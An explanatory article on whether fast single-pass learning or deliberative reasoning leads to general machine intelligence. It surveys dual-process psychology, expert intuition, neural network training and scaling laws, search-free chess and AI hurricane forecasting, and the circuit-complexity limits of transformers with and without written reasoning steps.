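# Fast Pattern-Based Learning and Deliberative Reasoning as Routes to General Machine Intelligence

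## Fast and slow thinking, in people and in machines

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems arrive at answers in two broad ways. Some go straight from question to answer, using patterns they learned in training. Others first search through possibilities, write out reasoning or check candidate answers. Chess players do both. A grandmaster usually sees a promising move within seconds of looking at a new position, and may then spend twenty minutes calculating how the opponent could reply. Chess programs can also work either way. They can rate a position with one run of a trained network, or search through thousands of continuations before choosing a move.

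Researchers disagree about whether fast pattern-based learning or deliberative reasoning leads to general machine intelligence, meaning AI that can perform, or efficiently learn, about the full range of mental tasks people can do. Some see fast pattern-based learning as a practical stepping stone. Others expect more from deliberation, a combination of the two, or something else. Much of the debate uses terms from psychology, as in Yoshua Bengio's 2019 talk *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, which called for extending deep learning to System 2, or deliberative, tasks. Psychologists still argue about whether the labels "System 1" and "System 2" correspond to anything real.

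### Dual-process theory

Dual-process theories divide human thinking into quick, intuitive processes and slow, reflective ones. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans proposed one of the first modern versions in the 1970s. In 1996 Steven Sloman argued that people have two separate reasoning systems, an associative one that works by similarity and a rule-based one that manipulates symbols. His main evidence was that people can hold two contradictory beliefs at once, as when they know that logic gives one answer but another still feels right. Keith Stanovich introduced the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999, and he and Richard West used them to explain why some people reason better than others. Daniel Kahneman brought the labels to a general readership in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011).

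In the standard illustration of fast and slow thinking, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is five cents. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that about half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective universities. Checking the answer takes a few seconds, but most of these students apparently didn't do it.

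Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, explain such errors by proposing that the quick process supplies a default answer and the slow process may or may not intervene. In Sloman's version, both processes run at the same time and compete. Evans and Stanovich also list the traits that theorists have attributed to each process. Quick thinking is supposed to be automatic, unconscious, associative, parallel and prone to bias, and slow thinking controlled, conscious, rule-based, serial and more often correct.

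The psychologists Evans and Stanovich treat nearly all of these as loose correlates. In their account, slow thinking has two defining features. It draws heavily on working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and it allows hypothetical thinking, in which a person keeps a supposition separate from beliefs about the actual world. Fast thinking runs automatically once triggered and needs no working memory. Evans and Stanovich now write "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of using the word "System", which suggests that the brain has exactly two systems, because fast thinking covers many different processes.

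### The objection that the traits come apart

Critics of dual-system theories had wanted more than new labels. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that speed and effort are matters of degree, that the paired traits do not reliably occur together, and that nobody had shown the two systems working independently of each other. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, made the second point by counting combinations of traits. Six either-or traits give 2^6 = 64 possible combinations. Dual-system theories include only two of them, and no one had seriously tested whether the other 62 occur.

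Kruglanski and Gigerenzer propose that intuitive and deliberate judgments both apply if–then rules, and that the same rule can serve either way. A person may favour a familiar name without noticing it, or may consciously adopt the strategy "pick the name I recognise". Used deliberately, that strategy predicted the winners of 128 men's singles matches at Wimbledon at least about as well as the official rankings did. However, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer define a rule so broadly that almost any judgment would probably count as rule-based. Their definition covers almost any mental link between a cue and a judgment, including unconscious associations and the assumptions behind visual illusions. In *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) had criticised Sloman's distinction for being similarly loose.

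David Melnikoff and John Bargh went further and called for psychologists to abandon the two-type scheme. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), they say that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control correlate. The essay *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes one of their examples, the bat-and-ball puzzle. The ten-cent answer has two traits that the scheme assigns to opposite types. It is uncontrollable, since no experiment has got people to think first of eight cents or thirteen, and it is intentional, since it comes to mind only if the person means to solve the puzzle.

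Evans, Stanovich and three colleagues replied that a dual-process theory needs only one feature to distinguish the two types of thinking, not a cluster of features. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a feature that correlates with no others is no use for prediction. They also quoted recent papers by four of the five that still group fast, automatic and effortless together. One of the four, Wim De Neys, has made a related criticism himself. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, he disputes the common assumption that intuition cannot produce certain answers.

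Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested whether quick and slow decisions need different explanations. They had 128 people make 60 choices each between two hypothetical stocks. Four experts with stated track records gave each stock a plus or a minus. About half the participants were told to decide quickly and intuitively, and the rest to reflect and take their time. The reflective group averaged 9.2 seconds per choice, compared with 5.6 for the intuitive group, and picked the statistically better stock 91% of the time, compared with 87%. Yet the mix of decision strategies did not differ detectably between the groups. For 59% of participants, the best fit was a network model in which all the evidence interacts at once until the network settles on an option, with no step-by-step rule.

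That is decent evidence that people don't switch mechanisms when making this kind of choice. It is weaker evidence about harder thinking, because all the information was on the screen at once and no step depended on the result of an earlier one, as steps do in long multiplication. Forst and Glöckner also acknowledge that their instructions may not have triggered the distinctive processes that Evans and Stanovich describe.

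### Intuition as recognition

The dispute over types does not settle how quick judgments can be good. Herbert Simon, an economist, a psychologist and a founder of AI, argued that a cue in the situation calls up information the expert has stored, and that this information contains the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," he wrote in 1992. On this view, a nurse who senses that an infant is seriously ill is recognizing the illness the same way a small child recognizes a dog.

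The idea grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often did not consider the best ones. William Chase and Simon later estimated that a master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about a decade of serious play to acquire.

Kahneman and Gary Klein both spent their careers studying intuition, Kahneman documenting its errors and Klein studying experts who get things right. When they compared their views, they found that they both accepted Simon's account. They drew from it two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them. The second condition covers the amount and type of practice as well as feedback, though people often shorten it to "good feedback".

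Buildings about to collapse in a fire probably give early signs, so an experienced fire commander's hunch deserves some trust. A trader's hunch about a stock deserves much less, because if public information could predict the price, the price would already reflect it. Kahneman and Klein note that even firefighters' hunches can fail in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structure, where the regularities exist but nobody has had the chance to learn them. People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early twentieth-century physician seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted.

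Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his forecasts were almost worthless, but he still had that feeling after learning this. Skill also varies within a single profession. Weather forecasters, for example, predict routine temperature and rainfall better than hail.

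Any system that answers from learned patterns, human or machine, needs patterns that hold in the world and enough examples to find them. If no such patterns exist, more data will not help. A machine can even have an advantage over people. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a personality test, then fitted a simple weighted formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Kahneman and Klein attributed this to inconsistency, since a clinician may judge the same case differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same result for the same scores.

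Recognition also rarely works alone, even in experts. Klein and his colleagues found that fire commanders under pressure usually used pattern recognition to come up with one option, rather than the two the researchers had expected them to compare. The commanders then briefly simulated that option in their heads to see whether it would work, and changed it or moved to the next if it did not.

### Terms from machine learning

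A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. These weights are the network's parameters, and large models have billions of them. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers to an output.

A token is a word or a piece of a word. A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next piece of text or other data across a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts at a task, a scoring rule rewards the better ones, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make similar attempts more likely.

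### A working distinction for machines

System 1 and System 2 do not map neatly onto language models. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) treat a language model with reasoning turned off as the counterpart of System 1, and the same model with reasoning set to high as the counterpart of System 2. In the practitioner's guide *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, Roitman (2026) classes language models in general as System 2 because they produce text one token at a time. The guide reserves System 1 for models that return a decision in one pass or a few, some of which vendors sell as "System One models". A language model with reasoning turned off is therefore System 1 in the first work and System 2 in the second. Both works offer the labels only as an analogy, and the analogy involves too many traits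 to settle which label fits.

A narrower distinction between systems is whether the computation behind an answer is fixed or can grow with the problem. A fast system, or single-pass system, is a learned system that uses a fixed amount of computation for each answer and writes out no intermediate steps. A deliberative system takes extra steps on a problem before answering.

A person recalls the answer to "3 × 2 =" but has to work out the answer to "17 × 24 =". A network that must answer in a single pass puts both prompts through the same layers and does about the same amount of computation on each. Longer inputs take more computation, but harder inputs of the same length do not. A model that can write out steps before it answers may produce 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 408. Each line it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the text does roughly the job that Evans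 and Stanovich assign to working memory.

The amount of computation a system uses has consequences, so Melnikoff and Bargh's complaint that a single defining feature predicts nothing does not apply here. A fixed number of steps mathematically limits which problems a system can solve, and more computation makes an answer more expensive.

The definition leaves out speed and accuracy. One pass through a very large network can take longer than several passes through a small one, and extra steps do not guarantee a better answer. Halimeh and colleagues ran 3,600 shopping agents, built on six commercial models, through a simulated online grocery. Each agent chose one product from each of six categories. Some saw a preselected option, and others saw a cue about what other people do. With high reasoning, the agents on average followed the preselected option less often but followed the social cue more.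 The first effect was concentrated in the providers' larger models and the second in the smaller ones. Evans had already listed the belief that quick thinking is always to blame for bias as a fallacy in human psychology.

The distinction fits worst in the most common case, a language model writing ordinary text. The model builds an answer y to a prompt x one token at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is a product:

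p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

A model takes T forward passes to write an answer of T tokens. Each pass is a fast step that can use everything the model has written so far. A 300-token email takes 300 passes because of its length, however easy the request is. If a model explains a verdict, the explanation can contribute to the computation behind that verdict only if the model writes it first.

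| System | Computation before the answer | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier naming the object in a photo | One forward pass | Fast |
| Language model held to a one-token reply | One forward pass | Fast |
| Language model drafting an email | One pass per token, with length set by the kind of text | Borderline |
| Language model reasoning in writing before it replies | One pass per token, with more tokens possible on hard problems | Deliberative |
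| Chess program that searches | Grows with the number of continuations it examines | Deliberative |

### What counts as general intelligence

Whether either kind of system leads to general intelligence depends on what the term means, and the definitions in use ask for different things.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this standard, price and reliability matter a great deal, and the ability to handle novelty matters only as far as paid work requires it. A cheap, fast system that handled most routine decisions would be progress towards the goal, even if it could learn nothing new after training. The standard also shifts with the labour market, because the mix of economically valuable work changes when machines take over some kinds of work and people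 move to others.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), rate a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. A "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one is above that. A general system must reach its level across a wide range of mostly mental tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues explicitly judge systems by what they can do, regardless of method, so an answer from one forward pass counts as much as one from an hour of search. The better approach in practice is then the one that improves the tasks where a system is weakest, since a few excellent results cannot make up for wide gaps.

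In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor measure of a system's intelligence, because developers can achieve high skill at almost any fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from the old. A program that needs millions of games to master chess does badly on this measure, however well it ends up playing. A child who learns to tell dogs from cats after a handful of examples does well, though innate abilities account for some of that success.

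A system that had trained on huge numbers of examples of every job in today's economy and answered each request in one pass could meet OpenAI's definition and rate highly on most of the tasks Morris and colleagues have in mind. If it then needed another million examples to learn a job invented next year, Chollet would call it highly skilled but not very intelligent. For fast learning to be a stepping stone in his sense, the patterns a system has already learned would have to help it learn the next skill from fewer examples.

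## How a system learns to answer in one pass

In a fast system, most of the computation behind an answer happens during training, before anyone asks the question.

### The training loop

Training repeats a short cycle. A program takes an example from the data, such as the words "The capital of Australia is" followed by "Canberra", and runs the opening words through the network. The last layer gives every possible next token a score. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. A loss function then measures how far the probabilities are from the right answer. Language models and most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss:

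L = −Σ q(z) ln p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability the network gives to answer z, q(z) is the target probability, and the sum runs over all possible answers. If only one answer is right, the formula reduces to L = −ln p(correct). The loss is 0 when the network gives the right answer a probability of 100%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.61 at 1%.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words. The table shows one update, treating the three scores as if they were the parameters.

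| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 1.000 | 2.000 | 0.000 | |
| Probability before | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 1.41 |
| Change in score | +0.755 | −0.665 | −0.090 | |
| Score after | 1.755 | 1.335 | −0.090 | |
| Probability after | 0.551 | 0.362 | 0.087 | 0.60 |

The changes come from calculus. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is p − q, the predicted probability minus the target, and the update subtracts that slope from the score. In a real network the scores depend on millions or billions of parameters. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the layers to find the slope for each parameter θ, and the program then moves the parameter a small distance downhill:

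θ ← θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Real steps are far smaller than the one in the table, and the program usually averages the slopes over a large batch of examples before it changes the parameters. Because all the examples share the same parameters, an update that helps with Canberra also slightly changes the answers to other questions. This sharing lets a network answer questions that were not in its training data, but it can also introduce errors.

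Cross-entropy also trains the network to output accurate probabilities. If "Canberra" follows these words 70% of the time in the training data and "Sydney" 30%, the network gets its lowest average loss by outputting exactly 70% and 30%. That loss is still 0.61, because the opening words don't show which city comes next.

### How loss falls with size and data

Larger networks and more data lower the loss in a fairly regular way. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the final losses of more than 400 language models:

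L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, like the 0.61 above, is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. The constants A, B, α and β come from the fit.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses about 0.35 for both exponents. Halving the size term then takes about seven times as many parameters, and halving the data term about seven times as much text. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so halving the whole gap above E takes about 50 times as much computation.

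The formula also shows how to divide a fixed training budget. When the exponents are equal, the loss is lowest where the two terms are equal, which gives D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). If B is 2.85 times A, that is about 20 tokens per parameter. Earlier advice favoured larger models trained for fewer steps because it extrapolated from the early stages of training runs. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the GPT-3 and Gopher models were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

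The twenty-to-one ratio minimizes only the computation used in training. Every forward pass through a smaller network takes less computation, so developers now often train small models on far more text than the formula implies. The formula is also less reliable outside the range of the data it was fitted to. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fitted the original runs well, but that when it was fitted only to smaller runs, its predictions for larger ones got worse as the gap in computation grew.

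### Learning from examples in the input

After training, a language model can learn a new task from its input without any change to its parameters. For example, a prompt might contain four film reviews, with the two favourable ones labelled "blue" and the two unfavourable ones "green", followed by a fifth review with no label. A capable model will usually give the right colour the highest probability, even if nobody trained it to use colours that way. Researchers call this in-context learning, a term that OpenAI popularised with GPT-3 in 2020.

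Answering in one pass works because the output depends on the whole input. Most language models are transformers, neural networks that use a step called attention. Attention lets the computation at each token draw on earlier tokens, giving more weight to those that seem relevant. For example, a model can find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Text is full of lists, tables and repeated names, so pretraining rewards this kind of computation.

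In-context learning can do more than copy. Shivam Garg and colleagues, in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), trained transformers on sequences of inputs and outputs, with each sequence generated by a different random linear function. Given examples from a new function, the transformers predicted its next output about as accurately as least squares, the standard statistical method for the task.

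Within fast learning, learning from examples in the input comes closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence, since a handful of examples can be enough. However, this ability required a great deal of pretraining, and the model retains what it learns only while the examples remain in its input.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a transformer could learn to play strong chess without calculating ahead. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. Stockfish searched for 50 milliseconds per move. This gave them 15.3 billion labelled moves, which would have taken Stockfish about 24 years to evaluate one after another.

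The largest transformer had 270 million parameters in 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues divided the chance of winning, from 0% to 100%, into 128 bins and trained the network to predict which bin Stockfish's estimate would fall into. They used a cross-entropy loss and spread some of the target probability over neighbouring bins. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in a typical position, and picks the move with the highest expected chance of winning. A harder position gets no extra passes unless it has more legal moves, and the program never works through the opponent's replies.

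In fast games on Lichess, the program reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Memorisation cannot explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data. A smaller version with 9 million parameters solved 88.9% of the puzzles.

Against other chess programs, the model was rated only 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training labels was rated 2713. A player rated 414 below an opponent can expect to score about 8% of the available points. The model's Lichess ratings against humans and against programs may differ partly because they come from separate pools of players. People also tend to resign lost games that a program would play on.

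The network had some characteristic weaknesses:

- **Repetition.** A game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times. The input describes the current position but not the earlier ones, so the network cannot detect this.
- **Drifting in won positions.** A forced checkmate in three moves and one in five both have a label of 100%, so the network has no reason to prefer the quicker one. It also has no record of its previous plan, and may switch between winning plans without finishing the game.
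- **Tactical errors.** A chess master who looked at its play found occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may punish more severely than people do.

To deal with the drifting, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish again. When the network rated its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. The program rated 2895 therefore had some help from search in finishing games it was already winning. The puzzle results are clearer evidence of what the network had learned.

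BT4, a more recent network from the open-source Leela Chess Zero project, uses even less computation per move because it rates all the moves in one forward pass. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), it plays at grandmaster level this way, and it won all five games against a human player rated above 2100.

The first network learned from labels that Stockfish produced by searching, and Leela's networks learn from games in which the program searches as it plays against itself. These results show that a network can learn much of what a search finds, but they don't show that it could have reached this level without search.

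### Forecasting hurricanes

Weather agencies have long predicted hurricanes by simulating the atmosphere on supercomputers, which solve equations for the movement of air and heat. Global simulations are good at predicting a storm's track, but their grids are too coarse to capture its core, so they tend to misjudge its strength. Regional simulations with finer grids are better at predicting strength but less accurate on track.

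*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a single Google DeepMind network that predicts both global weather and tropical cyclones. The team trained it on about 20 terabytes of global weather data and a 10-megabyte database of nearly 5,000 observed storms. The network takes in the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead, along with the position, strength and size of any tropical cyclones. The program feeds each prediction back in as input, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps, however hard the storm is to predict.

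Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that a 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips. Forecasters can therefore run 1,000 versions with small random variations. If hurricane-force winds reach a town in 200 of them, the estimated probability is 20%.

For storms from 2023 and 2024, the network's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 km, compared with 370 km for the leading global simulation. The network also predicted strength more accurately than a specialised regional simulation, with an error 3.75 knots smaller at three days.

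DeepMind's model has continued to do well in live use. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to September 6, 2026. DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks better than any other publicly available model, and beat the US National Hurricane Center's official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. Its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate as the official ones. The best strength forecasts came from HCCA, an aid that blends several models and corrects their biases. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that in October DeepMind's model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana.

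The comparison with the official forecasts is a little unfair to the forecasters. Lowry notes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials use them to decide on evacuations. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell were more accurate than the center's, but at first they changed much more from one run to the next.

The center uses the model as one source among several. Dan Brown, its operations chief, described the arrangement to the news agency AFP in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The center began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025, and in 2026 it added DeepMind's model to some of the averages that guide its forecasts. Specialists still decide which models best fit each storm and how to blend them.

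Conventional models still contribute. When Alet and colleagues added their network to a blend of existing models, track forecasts improved by 28% on average and strength forecasts by 6%. At longer range, the existing blend predicted strength better than the network did alone. The network also depends on physics for its inputs, since each forecast starts from the European forecasting centre's estimate of the current weather, which combines observations with a simulation. Brown said that physics-based models also provided the baseline from which the AI models learned.

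### When conditions change

The training loop corrects errors only on the training data. Many parameter settings can fit those examples about equally well and still give different answers on other inputs, and the loss does not directly favour the settings that will be right on new kinds of input. Softmax also produces probabilities that add up to 1 for any input, so a network can give a confident answer to a case unlike anything in its training data.

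Global weather records average conditions over areas about 28 km across, which smooths out the strongest winds near a hurricane's centre. A network trained only on these records therefore learns from storms that are weaker than real ones. In 2025 the European centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks about as well as DeepMind's, but Lowry describes its forecasts of strength as worse than using historical averages. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, August 2026) presents a fix that, according to Lowry, cut the error on 2025 storms to about a third of its previous size.

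DeepMind's hurricane model avoids much of this problem because it also learned from the database of observed storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested a general weather model that DeepMind built with the same method. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, the model gave the storm's actual path a higher probability than the European centre's simulation did. But its wind speed maps underestimated the strongest winds, even after further training on more accurate data.

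Sometimes the relevant cases are missing from the data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* uses the term "gray swan" for an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all storms of Category 3 or above from a weather model's training data, then tested it on Category 5 storms, the strongest class, which it could not forecast accurately. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere.

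Researchers disagree about how often this kind of failure occurs in practice. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that AI models underestimated record-breaking events, especially heat, more than a physics-based model did. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, replied that the comparison was unfair. Many AI models learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If temperatures of 34°C and 42°C are equally likely, such a model predicts 38°C and misses a possible record above 40°C that a single physics-based simulation might forecast.

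Wessel and colleagues instead compared a set of physics simulations with AI models that produce many possible forecasts. They looked at 2022 land temperatures that broke local records from 1979 to 2017, and counted a record as missed if it was hotter than every forecast in the set. The simulations missed 39–45% of the records, depending on how far ahead they forecast, and DeepMind's general weather model missed 9–17%. After a standard statistical correction, the simulations missed 9–16%, but the AI models still did better on the other measures of extreme heat.

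The heat results are compatible with Sun's experiment. A record temperature in one town may closely resemble hot days from other places in the network's training data, whereas Sun's model had no storms of Category 3 or above from any region in its training data.

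## What a single pass cannot compute

Many failures of fast systems come from gaps in their training data, and more data can fix them. Another limit is that a network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only a limited number of steps in a single pass when each step needs the result of the one before.

In a transformer, each layer processes all the tokens at once, using the output of the layer below. This suits modern chips, which do many calculations in parallel. But a step that needs an earlier result has to happen at a later stage of the pass, and the number of stages is fixed, however long or hard the input is. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes an estimate that one forward pass of GPT-3 involves about 400 sequential operations. A language model gets more steps by writing tokens, because each token goes back in at the bottom layer, carrying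 a result that may have taken every layer to compute.

### Tracking five shuffled cards

Suppose someone lays cards A to E in a row and then swaps two of them at a time.

| Swap | Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | D E B C A |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | D C B E A |
| 6 | 4 and 5 | D C B A E |
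| 7 | 1 and 5 | E C B A D |
| 8 | 2 and 3 | E B C A D |

A model that writes out the row after each swap only has to find the next swap, copy the previous row and exchange two letters on each line. A longer list of swaps takes more lines, but each line is hardly any harder to write.

A model that must answer immediately has to do all this inside the network. If it applies the swaps in order, it needs roughly one layer for each, so a long list requires more layers than it has.

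It is quicker to combine the swaps before looking at the cards. Swaps 1 and 2 together always rearrange a row into its second, fifth, third, fourth and first cards, written 25341. The other three pairs of swaps give 42135, 14352 and 53241. A network can work out all four results at once because none depends on another. A second round combines them into 45231 and 23451. A third round gives 52314, which turns ABCDE into EBCAD, the last row of the table.

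Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. A network with a few dozen layers could therefore handle a very long list in principle, if training led it to this method. But the number of rounds grows with the list, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few. No known method needs the same number of rounds for lists of every length.

### The theorem

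Computer scientists study this kind of limit using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that pass on ones and zeros. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve under these conditions:

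- The depth is constant, so it is the same for ten input bits as for ten million.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n.
- Each gate can take any number of inputs, and outputs 1 if enough of them are 1.
- A simple program can build the circuit for any input length. This condition, called uniformity, prevents anyone from hiding answers in the circuit's design.

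William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that circuits of this kind can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers and "log precision", which means that the numbers inside the network have at most c × log n bits, for some constant c. This assumption is fairly realistic, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20 and working models commonly use 16 bits or fewer for most of their numbers.

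The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. For a transformer with d layers, the whole circuit has a depth of:

3 + (9 + 2d₊) × d

Here d₊ is the constant depth of a circuit that adds n numbers. The depth of the full circuit grows with the number of layers but not with the length of the input. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the result holds under a stricter form of uniformity. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers that write no intermediate steps place them within TC0.

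Tracking five cards is a problem in the class NC1. Circuits for NC1 problems can grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, but each gate takes only two inputs. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that this problem is as hard as any in NC1. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1. If NC1 also contains problems outside TC0, then no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cards through lists of every length in one pass.

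Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0, but as of August 2026 nobody had proved it. Nobody had even proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. So although the theorem shows that a single pass stays within TC0, the claim that it cannot track five cards still depends on a conjecture.

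The theorem does not rule out many computations, including sorting a list and multiplying two long numbers, because TC0 circuits can do them. A model that gets 17 × 24 wrong in one pass has therefore not run into this limit. It may be too small, or training may not have led it to a good method. The theorem also does not establish how many swaps must make a particular model fail, because it describes what happens as inputs grow without limit while the network stays the same size.

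### What written steps add

The limit changes when a transformer can write intermediate tokens and read them back. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal showed how the limit depends on the number of written steps.

| Written steps for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log n | Only problems solvable with memory in proportion to log n |
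| In proportion to n | Only problems solvable in roughly n² time and with memory in proportion to n |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

In the proof for the last row, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each forward pass carries out one step of the machine, and the generated tokens record the machine's state and the tape's contents. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens.

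*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result by Zhiyuan Li and colleagues. They showed that, even with limited numerical precision, written steps let a transformer with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need more and more layers.

A few written steps may not be enough, and a large number can take too much computation. If a problem needs n³ steps, an input of 1,000 tokens takes a billion forward passes. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that running so many passes through a large transformer is probably impractical. Their theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them. A model can also make a mistake on any line it writes. If each line is right 99% of the time and the model never corrects itself, a 100-line solution will be entirely right only 37% of the time.

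The single-pass limit doesn't apply when a network runs repeatedly, whether through written reasoning or in other ways. DeepMind's hurricane model, for example, makes a 15-day forecast in a chain of 60 dependent passes, and a chess program can call a fast network at thousands of positions during a search. The theorem is a good reason not to expect one pass through a fixed network to handle every problem, but it does not justify rejecting fast networks as parts of a larger system.

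### How much models can do without writing

Early tests showed language models failing at problems well within the theoretical limit. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem. GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right. After further training on questions and answers without the working, GPT-3 did almost perfectly on problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. The models also did better when parts of the calculation had appeared in their training data. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were piecing together familiar calculations instead of following a general procedure. Multiplication is in TC0, so the theorem's limit on depth cannot explain these results.

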